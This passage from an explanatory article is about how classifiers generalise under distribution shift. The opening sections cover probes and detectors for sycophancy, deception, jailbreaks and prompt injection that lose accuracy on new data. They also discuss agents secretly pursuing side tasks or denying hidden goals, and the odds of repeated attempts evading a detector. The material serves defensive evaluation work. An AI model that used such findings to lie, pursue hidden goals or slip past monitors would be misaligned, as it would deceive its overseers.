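On new data, the sycophancy probe had an AUC of 0.861 but missed 95% of the cases at a 1% false alarm rate. The new test set kept the format of the training data, with a professor stating a belief and the model replying, and changed only the subject, to arithmetic. A simpler design that used only the last word of the reply caught 20.0% of the cases, still far below the 86.2% it caught on known data. In the example of 100,000 conversations, the high-stakes probe would find 94 of the 100 important ones if they resembled its training data and 7 if they resembled the new set, with 999 false alarms either way. Flagging 1%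 of conversations at random would find about one.

Model size may explain part of the weakness. Bajwa and Poesio note that McKenzie and colleagues, whose data they reused, reached an AUC of about 0.96 on the same new conversations using a model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. The known deception set had fewer than 100 honest examples, so a single false alarm would have pushed the false-alarm rate above 1%.

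Jailbreak and attack detectors show the same loss. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals. None caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at a false-alarm target of 1%, although the highest average AUC was 0.962. On held-out datasets, Fomin's probe caught 62.7% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 4.4% but 20.4% at a rate of 0.4%.

Released products can fail in the same way. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors. One was PIGuard, which an earlier comparison had judged effective based on a benchmark called BIPIA. At a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an AI agent using tools such as a calendar or a bank account. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The BIPIA attacks in Liu's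 test were absent from that data, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the 95.1% is a known-population score.

Training on the text of an attack did not ensure that a classifier would detect it in a new setting. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside tool output, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the cases with an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. The best detector on agent tasks, from Horizon-Labs, had trained on other examples of instructions hidden in tool output. It detected 82.2% of injections in AgentDojo and all of them in a second agent benchmark, but only 37.7% in BIPIA.

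The false-alarm limit matters even more for agents, because one task involves several tool calls and a single false alarm can stop the whole task. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including a message confirming a password change, and would have stopped 59.8% of harmless tasks. The detection rates at the 1% false-alarm limit are also somewhat inflated, because Liu chose each threshold on the test set itself.

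### What broader training data can do

The best evidence that probes can work on new data comes from training on a much larger and more varied dataset. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,016 conversations from 28 families of data, each labelled by whether the model knowingly stated something false. The dataset has equal numbers of true and false cases overall, no more than 8,000 conversations from any family, and balanced conversation lengths. In one family, each chat contains an honest or dishonest answer and ends with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which either yes or no can be a lie. Recognising the family therefore gives a probe little information about the label, unlike in most of the datasets that Fomin used.

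One study tested probes on agents that had been secretly instructed to carry out a side task while doing ordinary work. In one set of simulated workplaces, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance improved with more examples from each family. In another test, two versions of a model both denied having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. With a threshold set on known data, a probe caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-alarm rate.

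These results show that a probe can keep both its ranking and its threshold on some new populations, but not that it will do so on every one. The researchers also adapted one part of the method to the tests. After each action, they asked the agent a question and read the probe's output on the answer. They used a more specific question for the second set of workplaces because general questions caused false alarms in its long sessions. Probes are known to do poorly on long inputs, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they also struggle with conversations of many turns.

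### Shift and deliberate attack

All these tests measure distribution shift. The test prompts come from a new source, but nobody wrote them to get past the particular classifier under test. An attacker can write prompts for that purpose. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks from a new dataset, and an attacker can keep trying variations that each have an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one has succeeded is 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts.

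Fomin warns that a small gap between accuracy on known and new datasets does not guarantee safety, citing Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Liu describes detection rates on fixed benchmarks as upper bounds for the same reason. A detector that scores poorly on a new dataset can be rejected, since attackers can reuse those prompts, but one that scores well must still be tested by people trying to defeat it.

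False alarms are different because ordinary users are not trying to trigger the detector. A test on harmless traffic from a new source therefore gives a valid estimate of the false alarm rate, provided that the traffic resembles what the detector will receive in use.

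## Whether the known-population score predicts the new-population score

Developers could save most of the time and money they spend building and labelling a second test set if a classifier's score on the known population reliably predicted its score on the new one. This did not hold for Fomin's four probes, which scored almost the same under cross-validation but very differently on left-out datasets. In image recognition, though, researchers have found many cases where the first score predicts the second very well.

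### Plotting one score against the other

The best-known test of whether accuracy on a known population predicts accuracy on a new one is *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They paired each known population with a new one that used the same categories, trained models on the known population alone, and tested every model on both. Then they plotted each model as a dot, with its accuracy on the known population on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the new one on the vertical axis.

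A model that is equally accurate on both populations lies on the diagonal of such a plot. Most dots lay below it, as the earlier evidence on gaps suggested. Surprisingly, for many pairs of populations the dots formed an almost straight line. Older theory only limited how far the two accuracies could differ, so the dots could have scattered anywhere within that limit.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in new-population scores that a fitted line accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

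| Known population | New population | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same categories, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite photos from 2002 to 2013 | Photos from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, with pretrained networks | New camera sites | 66 | 0.881 |
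| Wildlife photos, with networks trained from scratch | New camera sites | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing how a CIFAR-10 model was trained changed its scores on both populations, but the scores still fell on the same line. This held for models trained on only 1% of the training images, models whose training ended early, and models of different sizes.

### Why the axes are stretched

The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a point of accuracy is harder to gain.

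Plain percentages cause trouble at the extremes because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, while a sloping line eventually does both. Recht and colleagues fitted a line in plain percentages to their CIFAR-10 results:

new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

It gives a negative accuracy to any classifier that scored below 43% on the original test.

A simple model of the data suggests where the straight lines come from. Suppose that each of two categories is a round cloud of points, with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. A linear classifier that separates them along a direction θ (of length 1) has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the area under the bell curve. In the new population, let the centres move to plus and minus αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and let the spread become γσ. The accuracy is then

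Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ)/(γσ))

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero. That leaves

probit(new) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(known)

which is a straight line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier that is 97.7% accurate on the known population scores 91.9% on the new one, and a classifier at 84.1% scores 75.8%.

The derivation assumes that the clouds keep their shape. When researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 test pictures, which changes the shape, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the pictures. The derivation also assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. A shortcut that reverses in the new population breaks this assumption, because the shift then runs along a direction the classifier uses.

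Tumour detection in tissue slides was the clearest case in which the known-population score failed to predict the new-population score. Models were trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. Those that were 95% accurate on the known hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model's scores over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

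### Effective robustness

When a line does fit, it gives a fairer way to compare models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the example of one model that is 80% accurate on the known population and 75% on the new one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the new population, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness as a model's height above the line:

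effective robustness = new accuracy − the new accuracy that the line predicts from the known accuracy

Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet is new = 1.11 × original − 20.2. For ResNet-152, a widely used network with an original score of 78.3%, it predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. The network actually scored 67.0% on the rebuilt test, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. The same calculation for other models gives:

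| Model | Original accuracy | Predicted new accuracy | Actual new accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | +0.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% | +0.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.2% | 61.9% | −0.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% | +1.5 |
| Fisher vectors, a method older than deep networks | 35.1% | 18.8% | 24.1% | +5.3 |

The margin of error on each new score is up to one point, so the first three models are effectively on the line. Fisher vectors, the old method in the last row, do better than the line predicts mostly because the line is drawn in plain percentages. A probit line through the best network and AlexNet predicts 25.3% for Fisher vectors, slightly more than they scored.

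Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 designed to be robust. Most techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions among accurate models were some trained on much more data than ImageNet, which were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line. However, another model trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. The source of the extra data seems to matter more than the amount. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), adding more of the same kind of data to a training set does not change effective robustness on these shifts.

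High effective robustness doesn't make a model worth using. In a test on neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images stood 6.7 points above the line on average. But the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Making a model worse can also raise its effective robustness. If the best ImageNet network guessed at random on half of the images, it would score about 41.5% on the original test and 36.2% on the rebuilt one. The probit line predicts only about 31% on the rebuilt test, so the network would have more than 5 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy on the new population, which they call relative robustness.

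### What developers need before they have a line

Developers cannot use known data to calculate the slope or offset of the line relating known-population accuracy to new-population accuracy. For a classifier that is 80% accurate on the known population, the CIFAR-10 line predicts 62.5% accuracy on the new population and the ImageNet line predicts 68.6%, even though researchers made each new test set by copying the procedure used for the original.

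To draw the line, developers need at least two models of clearly different accuracy and enough labelled cases from the new population to score both. With those cases, they can also measure their own classifier's new accuracy directly. The line saves work later, when they want to predict the scores of further models without testing them. *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that if scores fall on a line under one shift, they probably will under similar shifts too, as they did for the several collections that the researchers paired with CIFAR-10.

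Developers who only want to choose between classifiers don't need to know how steep the line is, only whether it rises. If it does, the models rank in the same order on both populations, so the model with the best known-population score would also be the best on the new population. But the line might fall, which would reverse the order.

### Falling lines on real data

In the earlier example, Classifier A, which relied on the background marker, scored higher than Classifier B on the known population and lower on the new one, so a line through their two dots slopes downwards. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in real-world data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

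They started with the tumour slides. They took ten copies of a network that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starts, and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten different seeds and one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also used a method that trains 24 versions of the last layer together and penalises pairs that rely on the same features. The penalty produced models with a much wider range of scores.

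Within each of the ten copies, the ordinary models generally became more accurate on the known hospitals and less accurate on the new one as training continued. This trend was easy to miss because their scores on the known hospitals differed only slightly, but it was obvious among the more varied models. In several plots, accuracy on the new hospital rose with accuracy on the known hospitals to a peak and then fell, so the models that were most accurate on the known hospitals were not the most accurate on the new one.

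Teney and colleagues then reproduced the mistake they think hid this trade-off in earlier work. They kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and put all ten copies on one plot. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar known scores and very different new ones. A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported such a band and no sign of a trade-off. Researchers who keep only models with top known scores will get the same result, because they remove the models that could show the trade-off.

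On five other datasets, this time using standard training methods, they found some degree of inverse relation in four:

| Task | Relation between known and new scores |
|---|---|
| Sorting paper abstracts into 172 fields, with later papers as the new population | Clear trade-off |
| Classifying birds on backgrounds whose link to the species reverses | Clear trade-off |
| Detecting toxic comments | Pronounced when they retrained the whole network, minimal when they retrained only the last layer |
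| Classifying yearbook portraits as male or female, with other years as the new population | Small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| Predicting whether patients return to hospital | Mostly positive |

The bird pictures are artificial, so they show only that the effect occurs when someone builds it in. The abstracts are better evidence because nobody designed the shift to lower accuracy. On the abstracts, a developer who kept the version from each training run that scored best on the known population would have missed the version that did best on later papers.

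Wrong labels can also cause a falling line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on the new population under such conditions.

These results show that a higher score on the known population does not always mean a higher score on the new one. They do not show how often exceptions occur, and Teney and colleagues say the frequency is hard to estimate. The researchers suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. After a mild shift, the dots form a rising line. A larger shift makes more of the learned features misleading, and the dots can scatter or fall. After an extreme shift, every model does badly and the dots lie flat along the bottom of the plot. The researchers describe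 this ordering as informal, and developers would have to know the size of the shift to use it.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut working

The rising lines may reflect the choice of test sets more than the behavior of classifiers. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks for new populations lack the kind of shift that lowers the accuracy of a classifier relying on a shortcut. These benchmarks are therefore misspecified for testing whether a training method avoids shortcuts, which is what researchers use them for.

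Their condition for a well-specified benchmark is that a model that relies on the shortcut must do worse on the new population than one that doesn't. It isn't enough for the shortcut to become a little less reliable. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, in which the shortcut's link with the label must either reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. In the example of the two classifiers, Classifier A's accuracy equals the share of cases where the marker agrees with the label:

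| Marker agrees with the label in the new population | Classifier A | Classifier B | Does the test favour the classifier without the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | No |
| 92% | 92% | 90% | No |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| 5% (reversed) | 5% | 90% | Yes |

A test with the marker at 92% contains a real shift, and Classifier A loses accuracy on the test but still ranks first. A researcher who had invented a method for producing classifiers like B would conclude from this test that the method was useless.

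This may explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best specialised methods across their seven datasets. If shortcuts still help on most of the test sources, methods that avoid them have no advantage.

Salaudeen and colleagues proved that the line disappears when their condition holds, so a strong rising line is a sign that a benchmark does not test for shortcuts. They examined widely used datasets, including several from DomainBed and from WILDS, the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, and found that most still showed the line. Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), adds that the researchers found shortcuts to be a concern in a collection of 2 million public comments from news sites. For future benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for outside events that change the data,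 such as a pandemic. They also advise against averaging results over several datasets, since this can hide the result of one well-specified test among many poorly specified ones.

A scattered plot is weaker evidence than a line. It does not show that a benchmark is good at exposing shortcuts, because random noise broke the line on CIFAR-10 with no known shortcut involved.

The line has a reasonable defense. The shifts in satellite photos and wildlife cameras occur in the real world, and if shortcuts keep working on most such shifts, the known score is a good guide in most of the cases that matter. In all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's prediction tasks, models with every feature did better on both populations, which supports this view. Preferring benchmarks without a line is also somewhat circular, because selecting cases where the known score fails to predict the new one guarantees that result.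 And a benchmark that detects shortcuts poorly can still give a sound estimate of how a classifier will do on next year's satellite photos.

The word "most" is the weak point in this answer, because researchers chose these datasets for their availability and suitable labels. The share of benchmarks with a line is therefore not an estimate of the share of real uses with one. The chest-tube shortcut described earlier, for example, could go unnoticed in tests at many hospitals. A rising line can also hide groups of cases where the relation reverses, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. The line is a good reason to trust the ranking of models under a shift that somebody has already measured, but relying on it under an unmeasured shift means guessing which kind of shift the developers are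 facing.

### Estimating new accuracy without labels

Unlabelled cases from a new population are often easy to get. Hospital B has thousands of its own X-rays, even if no radiologist has time to label them for a test. Several methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy from such cases.

One method estimates accuracy on the new population from the classifier's confidence in its answers. In its simplest form, the developers measure how much average confidence falls from the known population to the new one and assume that accuracy falls by the same amount. If a classifier is 89% accurate at Hospital A, and its average confidence is 91% there and 80% at Hospital B, its estimated accuracy at Hospital B is 89 − 11 = 78%.

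Another uses agreement between models. Two models that give different answers can't both be right, and counting disagreements takes no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), researchers plotted how often pairs of neural networks agreed on the known population against how often they agreed on the new one. When the accuracies of the networks followed a tight line (an R² of at least 0.95), the agreements followed a line with almost the same slope and offset. The method therefore supplies the two numbers that developers otherwise need labels to find:

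1. Train several networks on the known population.
2. Count how often each pair agrees on held-out known cases and on unlabelled new cases. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% and 80%, and another on 80% and 66%.
3. Fit a line to these pairs on the probit scale. Here the slope is 0.975 and the offset is −0.408.
4. Put the classifier's known accuracy into the line. For 89%, the probit is 1.227, and 0.975 × 1.227 − 0.408 = 0.788, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%.

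In practice, developers would use many more than two pairs. The researchers also found that where the accuracies followed a line only loosely (an R² of 0.75 or less), the agreements did too. Developers can therefore treat a scattered agreement plot as a warning that the estimate may be wrong, and they need no labels to make the plot. The researchers observed these patterns on eight datasets, and there is no guarantee that they hold on others.

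Both methods can fail completely when classifiers share a shortcut. Suppose the marker that Classifier A relies on appears as often in the new photographs as in the old ones but is no longer related to the label. Classifier A's confidence stays at, say, 95%, because its input looks the same as before. The first method therefore estimates no loss of accuracy, though accuracy has fallen from 95% to 50%. A second network that had learned the same marker would agree with Classifier A on nearly every photograph, and both would be wrong on about half of them, so the second method would also miss the drop.

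*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, supports this concern. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 when the method puts the results in the same order as their true accuracies and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Most methods did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. They also failed on datasets where the new population had a different mix of subgroups and the subgroups had a strong shortcut built in.

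To find out whether the shortcut was responsible, the researchers ran five of the methods on each of the seven categories of PACS, a collection of pictures in several visual styles. Each category is a subgroup without a strong shortcut. The failure did not recur, and the average correlation for a category was between 0.637 and 0.786. The agreement method did best on most of the categories, with correlations from 0.677 to 0.916, while another method, MaNo, never exceeded 0.511. These results fit the reasoning about Classifier A, but PACS also differs in other ways from the datasets where the methods failed, so the comparison does not show that the shortcut caused the failure. A method with a high rank correlation orders the results well, but its estimates could still all be 10 points too high.

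Labelling a few hundred cases is usually possible even when labelling thousands is not. A random sample of 400 labelled X-rays from Hospital B would give the classifier's accuracy there to within about 5 percentage points, whether or not the classifier uses a shortcut.

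## Failures hidden inside the new-population average

A score on a new population is an average over its test cases, so it can hide a weak group just as a pooled score can hide a weak population. Suppose Model B's 80% accuracy at Hospital B came from these 1,000 patients:

| Patients at Hospital B | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, fixed X-ray machine | 500 | 440 | 88% |
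| 65 or over, fixed X-ray machine | 300 | 246 | 82% |
| Under 65, portable machine | 120 | 78 | 65% |
| 65 or over, portable machine | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the named groups within a test set, here 45%. It depends on how developers divide the cases. If they split these patients only by age, they would find 84% accuracy for the younger ones and 74% for the older ones, but would not learn that the model is wrong about more than half of the older patients on portable machines.

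### Groups that the data name

Researchers often group images by both their label and a suspected shortcut. Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, which gives four groups. Land birds on water and water birds on land are rare in training, and a network with ordinary training was only 60% accurate on them in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). If the training data record each image's group, developers can train a classifier to reduce the worst group's error instead of the average error, as in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019).

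Groups can also be places, such as the five world regions covered by the satellite photos in *Accuracy on the Line*. Most models did worst on photos from Africa, which had the second-fewest training images. Oceania had the fewest, so a group's size in the training data does not reliably predict where a classifier will be weakest.

The worst group is often small in the test data too. *ODP-Bench* uses the worst group of some collections as the whole new population. In one collection of portraits, most of the blond people in the training images are women. The worst group there consists mostly of blond men and has 180 test images. Accuracy measured on 180 images has a margin of error of up to 7 points.

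### Groups that nobody recorded

Developers cannot calculate accuracy for a group that nobody has recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this problem hidden stratification. Their best-known example is the chest-tube shortcut described earlier. A network trained on the NIH collection had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs. A radiologist looked through its mistakes, noticed that many of the missed cases had no tube, and labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a tube or not. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a tube, they dominated the overall score. The test images came from the known population, but the same shortcut could work at other hospitals.

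Reviewing mistakes in this way works only if the reader notices the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried two other ways to find hidden groups:

- **Label the subtypes in advance.** A radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures by location and appearance. A network with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of them overall, but 91.1% of the 81 fractures in one location and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. This method misses any subtype that the person who draws up the list leaves out.
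- **Let a program form the groups.** The researchers clustered images by the network's internal representation of them and compared error rates between clusters. Among collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a tube, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of limbs, the clusters barely separated the known subtypes.

Clustering may fail because of how networks are trained. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore differences that don't matter for the task, so a network's representation may contain little information about how the image was taken.

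In a larger study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on 223,228 chest X-rays. They tested a classifier that looked for enlarged hearts, and clustered images using its outputs and a second network's description of each image. When they divided the test images by recorded attributes such as sex, age and other diagnoses, the lowest accuracy in any group was 80%. Among the 15 groups found by clustering, the lowest was 61%.

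That comparison overstates the discovery. In the 61% group, the classifier called almost every image positive, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. The program used the classifier's outputs to form the groups, so this one consisted largely of confident positive answers, 61% of which were right. The second-worst group, at 76%, was more informative because it contained many patients with pacemakers. Other groups, including one where the classifier detected only 22% of the enlarged hearts, had no explanation in the records.

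### Searching for cases where better models do worse

An average can also hide a reversal in the ranking of models. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Known population | New population: 700 typical cases | New population: 300 other cases | Whole new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

The previous section showed that accuracy on the whole new population rises with accuracy on the known one, but accuracy on 300 of the 1,000 new cases falls as accuracy on the known population rises.

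Teney and colleagues had found falling lines by widening the range of models. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied the test cases instead. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the known population, between 710 and 4,200 for each collection, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out known cases.
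2. Run every model on every new-population case and record a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one.
3. Choose a subset size S, for example 1,000 cases.
4. Search for the S cases on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their known accuracy.
5. Repeat for other sizes.

Step 4 cannot try every subset, because even a few hundred cases have more subsets than any computer could check. The method therefore gives each case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce

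correlation(known accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

The second term is a penalty that grows as the total weight moves away from S, and λ sets its strength. The researchers compute the correlation on the probit scale.

Researchers trained 1,800 models on four public chest X-ray collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the known collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86, but on a chosen subset of 55,000 new images it was −0.60. At a wildlife camera site absent from training, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 images and −0.77 on a chosen 1,000.

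A table in the paper's appendix shows the largest subset in each collection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the researchers' cut-off for a falling line. It also gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| New population | All cases | Chosen subset | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
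| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects, from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Objects, in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

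For chest X-rays, the appendix gives −0.46 and the paper's main text gives −0.60, but both are negative. The result is strongest for the comments and for slightly smaller sets of X-rays, with a rank correlation of −0.87 on 50,000 images. It is weakest for the second hospital's tumour slides and for the sketches, where the rank correlation stayed positive, so the falling line there depends on a minority of the models. The rank correlation for the 1,000 wildlife images was also far weaker than the headline −0.77, at −0.22.

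### Could the search have created the pattern?

Searching so many subsets could produce a falling line by chance, so the researchers used 60% of the models to choose the cases, 20% to choose the settings and the last 20% to measure the correlations in the table. The falling lines also appeared in that last group, which had played no part in the search.

Models of the same family may still share quirks. In a further test, the researchers split the models by family, so that one common type of network appeared only in the search or only in the final measurement. The correlations weakened, but the conclusions stayed the same.

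Two other checks compared the chosen cases with different subsets of the same size. Random subsets gave correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, much like the full sets, so taking fewer cases does not by itself make the correlation negative. Subsets of the most often misclassified cases usually gave correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect does more than collect hard cases. The evidence is less clear for X-rays, where the 5,000 most often misclassified images gave −0.40, compared with −0.98 for the 5,000 that OODSelect chose.

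Wrong labels could also cause a falling line, but another of the paper's results counts against this explanation. In a task with two answers, a better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image, which then counts as a mistake. The researchers tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on the known population. On the subsets OODSelect chose, these models' accuracy rose with their accuracy on the known population, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Wrong labels should have lowered the better vision-language models' accuracy too, whereas a shortcut learned from the known population would affect only the models trained on it.

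The researchers warn that this result does not show that vision-language models avoid shortcuts. Either the known and new cases were both absent from the models' training data or, since many of these collections are public, both may have been in it.

None of these checks used fresh cases. The final measurement used new models but the same images the search had picked, so it is unclear what share of the next 71,433 X-rays from the same hospital would behave the same way.

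It is also hard to say what the chosen cases have in common. "Pleural Other", a label for conditions of the lung's lining, applied to 68% of the chosen X-rays and 61% of the full set, a small difference. For the other image collections, the researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the chosen pictures. The answers for wildlife images included frost and motion blur, which seem plausible. But one answer for a collection of ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people was "x-ray or radiographic", which does not seem to fit those pictures.

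### What a negative correlation does not mean

A negative correlation shows that models with higher accuracy on the known population tend to have lower accuracy on the subset, but it doesn't show how accurate they are there. On the tumour slides, every model stayed above chance on the chosen subset, whereas on the wildlife images some models were near or below chance. The correlation also doesn't show how much subset accuracy is lost by choosing the model that does best on the known population. If five models score 80%, 82%, 84%, 86% and 88% on the known population and 71.0%, 70.9%, 70.8%, 70.7% and 70.6% on a subset, the correlation is −1, but the model that does best on the known population is only 0.4 points behind the best model on the subset.

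Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. The correlations support a weaker statement. With a correlation of −0.46, many models depart from the trend, so the model that does best on the known population need not be the worst on the subset, and it may still be right about most of the patients in it. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their abstract, changing an earlier statement that the rising line "is often" an artifact of averaging to "can be" in the published version.

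If a hospital is choosing one model for all its patients, the rising line on the full set still supports choosing the model with the best score on the known population. The falling line matters if another model would serve some patients better, or if the hospital's mix of patients shifts towards the affected group.

Few developers could run the search, because it needs hundreds or thousands of trained models and a label for every new case. The paper lists 106 to 350 hours of graphics card time for each collection. The researchers have released the subsets, so others can use them as extra test sets for the same collections.

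### How finely to divide a test set

If large groups can hide failures, it may seem best to use as many small groups as possible. But smaller groups have wider margins of error, and the lowest of many noisy scores will look bad even if nothing is wrong. Suppose a classifier is exactly 80% accurate in every group, and developers divide 1,000 test cases equally:

| Number of groups | Cases in each | Lowest accuracy to expect by chance |
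|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 5 | 200 | about 77% |
| 10 | 100 | about 74% |
| 20 | 50 | about 69% |
| 50 | 20 | about 58% |

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the same point about worst-group accuracy and proposes using the average accuracy of the three worst groups instead, a steadier measure when there are many small groups.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much harder improvements are to detect when a test is divided into groups. They compared 22 sets of instructions for a language model that judged whether one sentence contradicted another. On all 4,991 test cases, 17 sets were significantly better than the original instructions. The researchers then split the same cases and answers into ten random groups and compared the instructions by their worst group. The improvements were as large on average, but none was significant, because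 each group's margin of error was about three times as wide.

Which group is worst can also depend on chance. When Marchenko and Somov redrew random samples from a test of toxic comments with eight groups, the originally worst group stayed worst in fewer than half of the samples. In another test, which covered six languages, new instructions raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov recommend also reporting the change for the group that started out worst.

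Dividing patients by several attributes at once quickly produces small groups. Two sexes, five age bands, four scanners and three hospitals give 120 groups, or about eight patients each in a test of 1,000. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found enough cases for a reliable comparison in only 57 of 156 clinical subgroups, and its intervals were too narrow below about 100 cases. Developers often drop tiny groups or merge them into "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), which can hide the patients that the division was meant to reveal. That paper estimates performance for all the groups together with a regression model, and reports that this is more accurate than estimating each group separately, even for groups with fewer than 25 cases.

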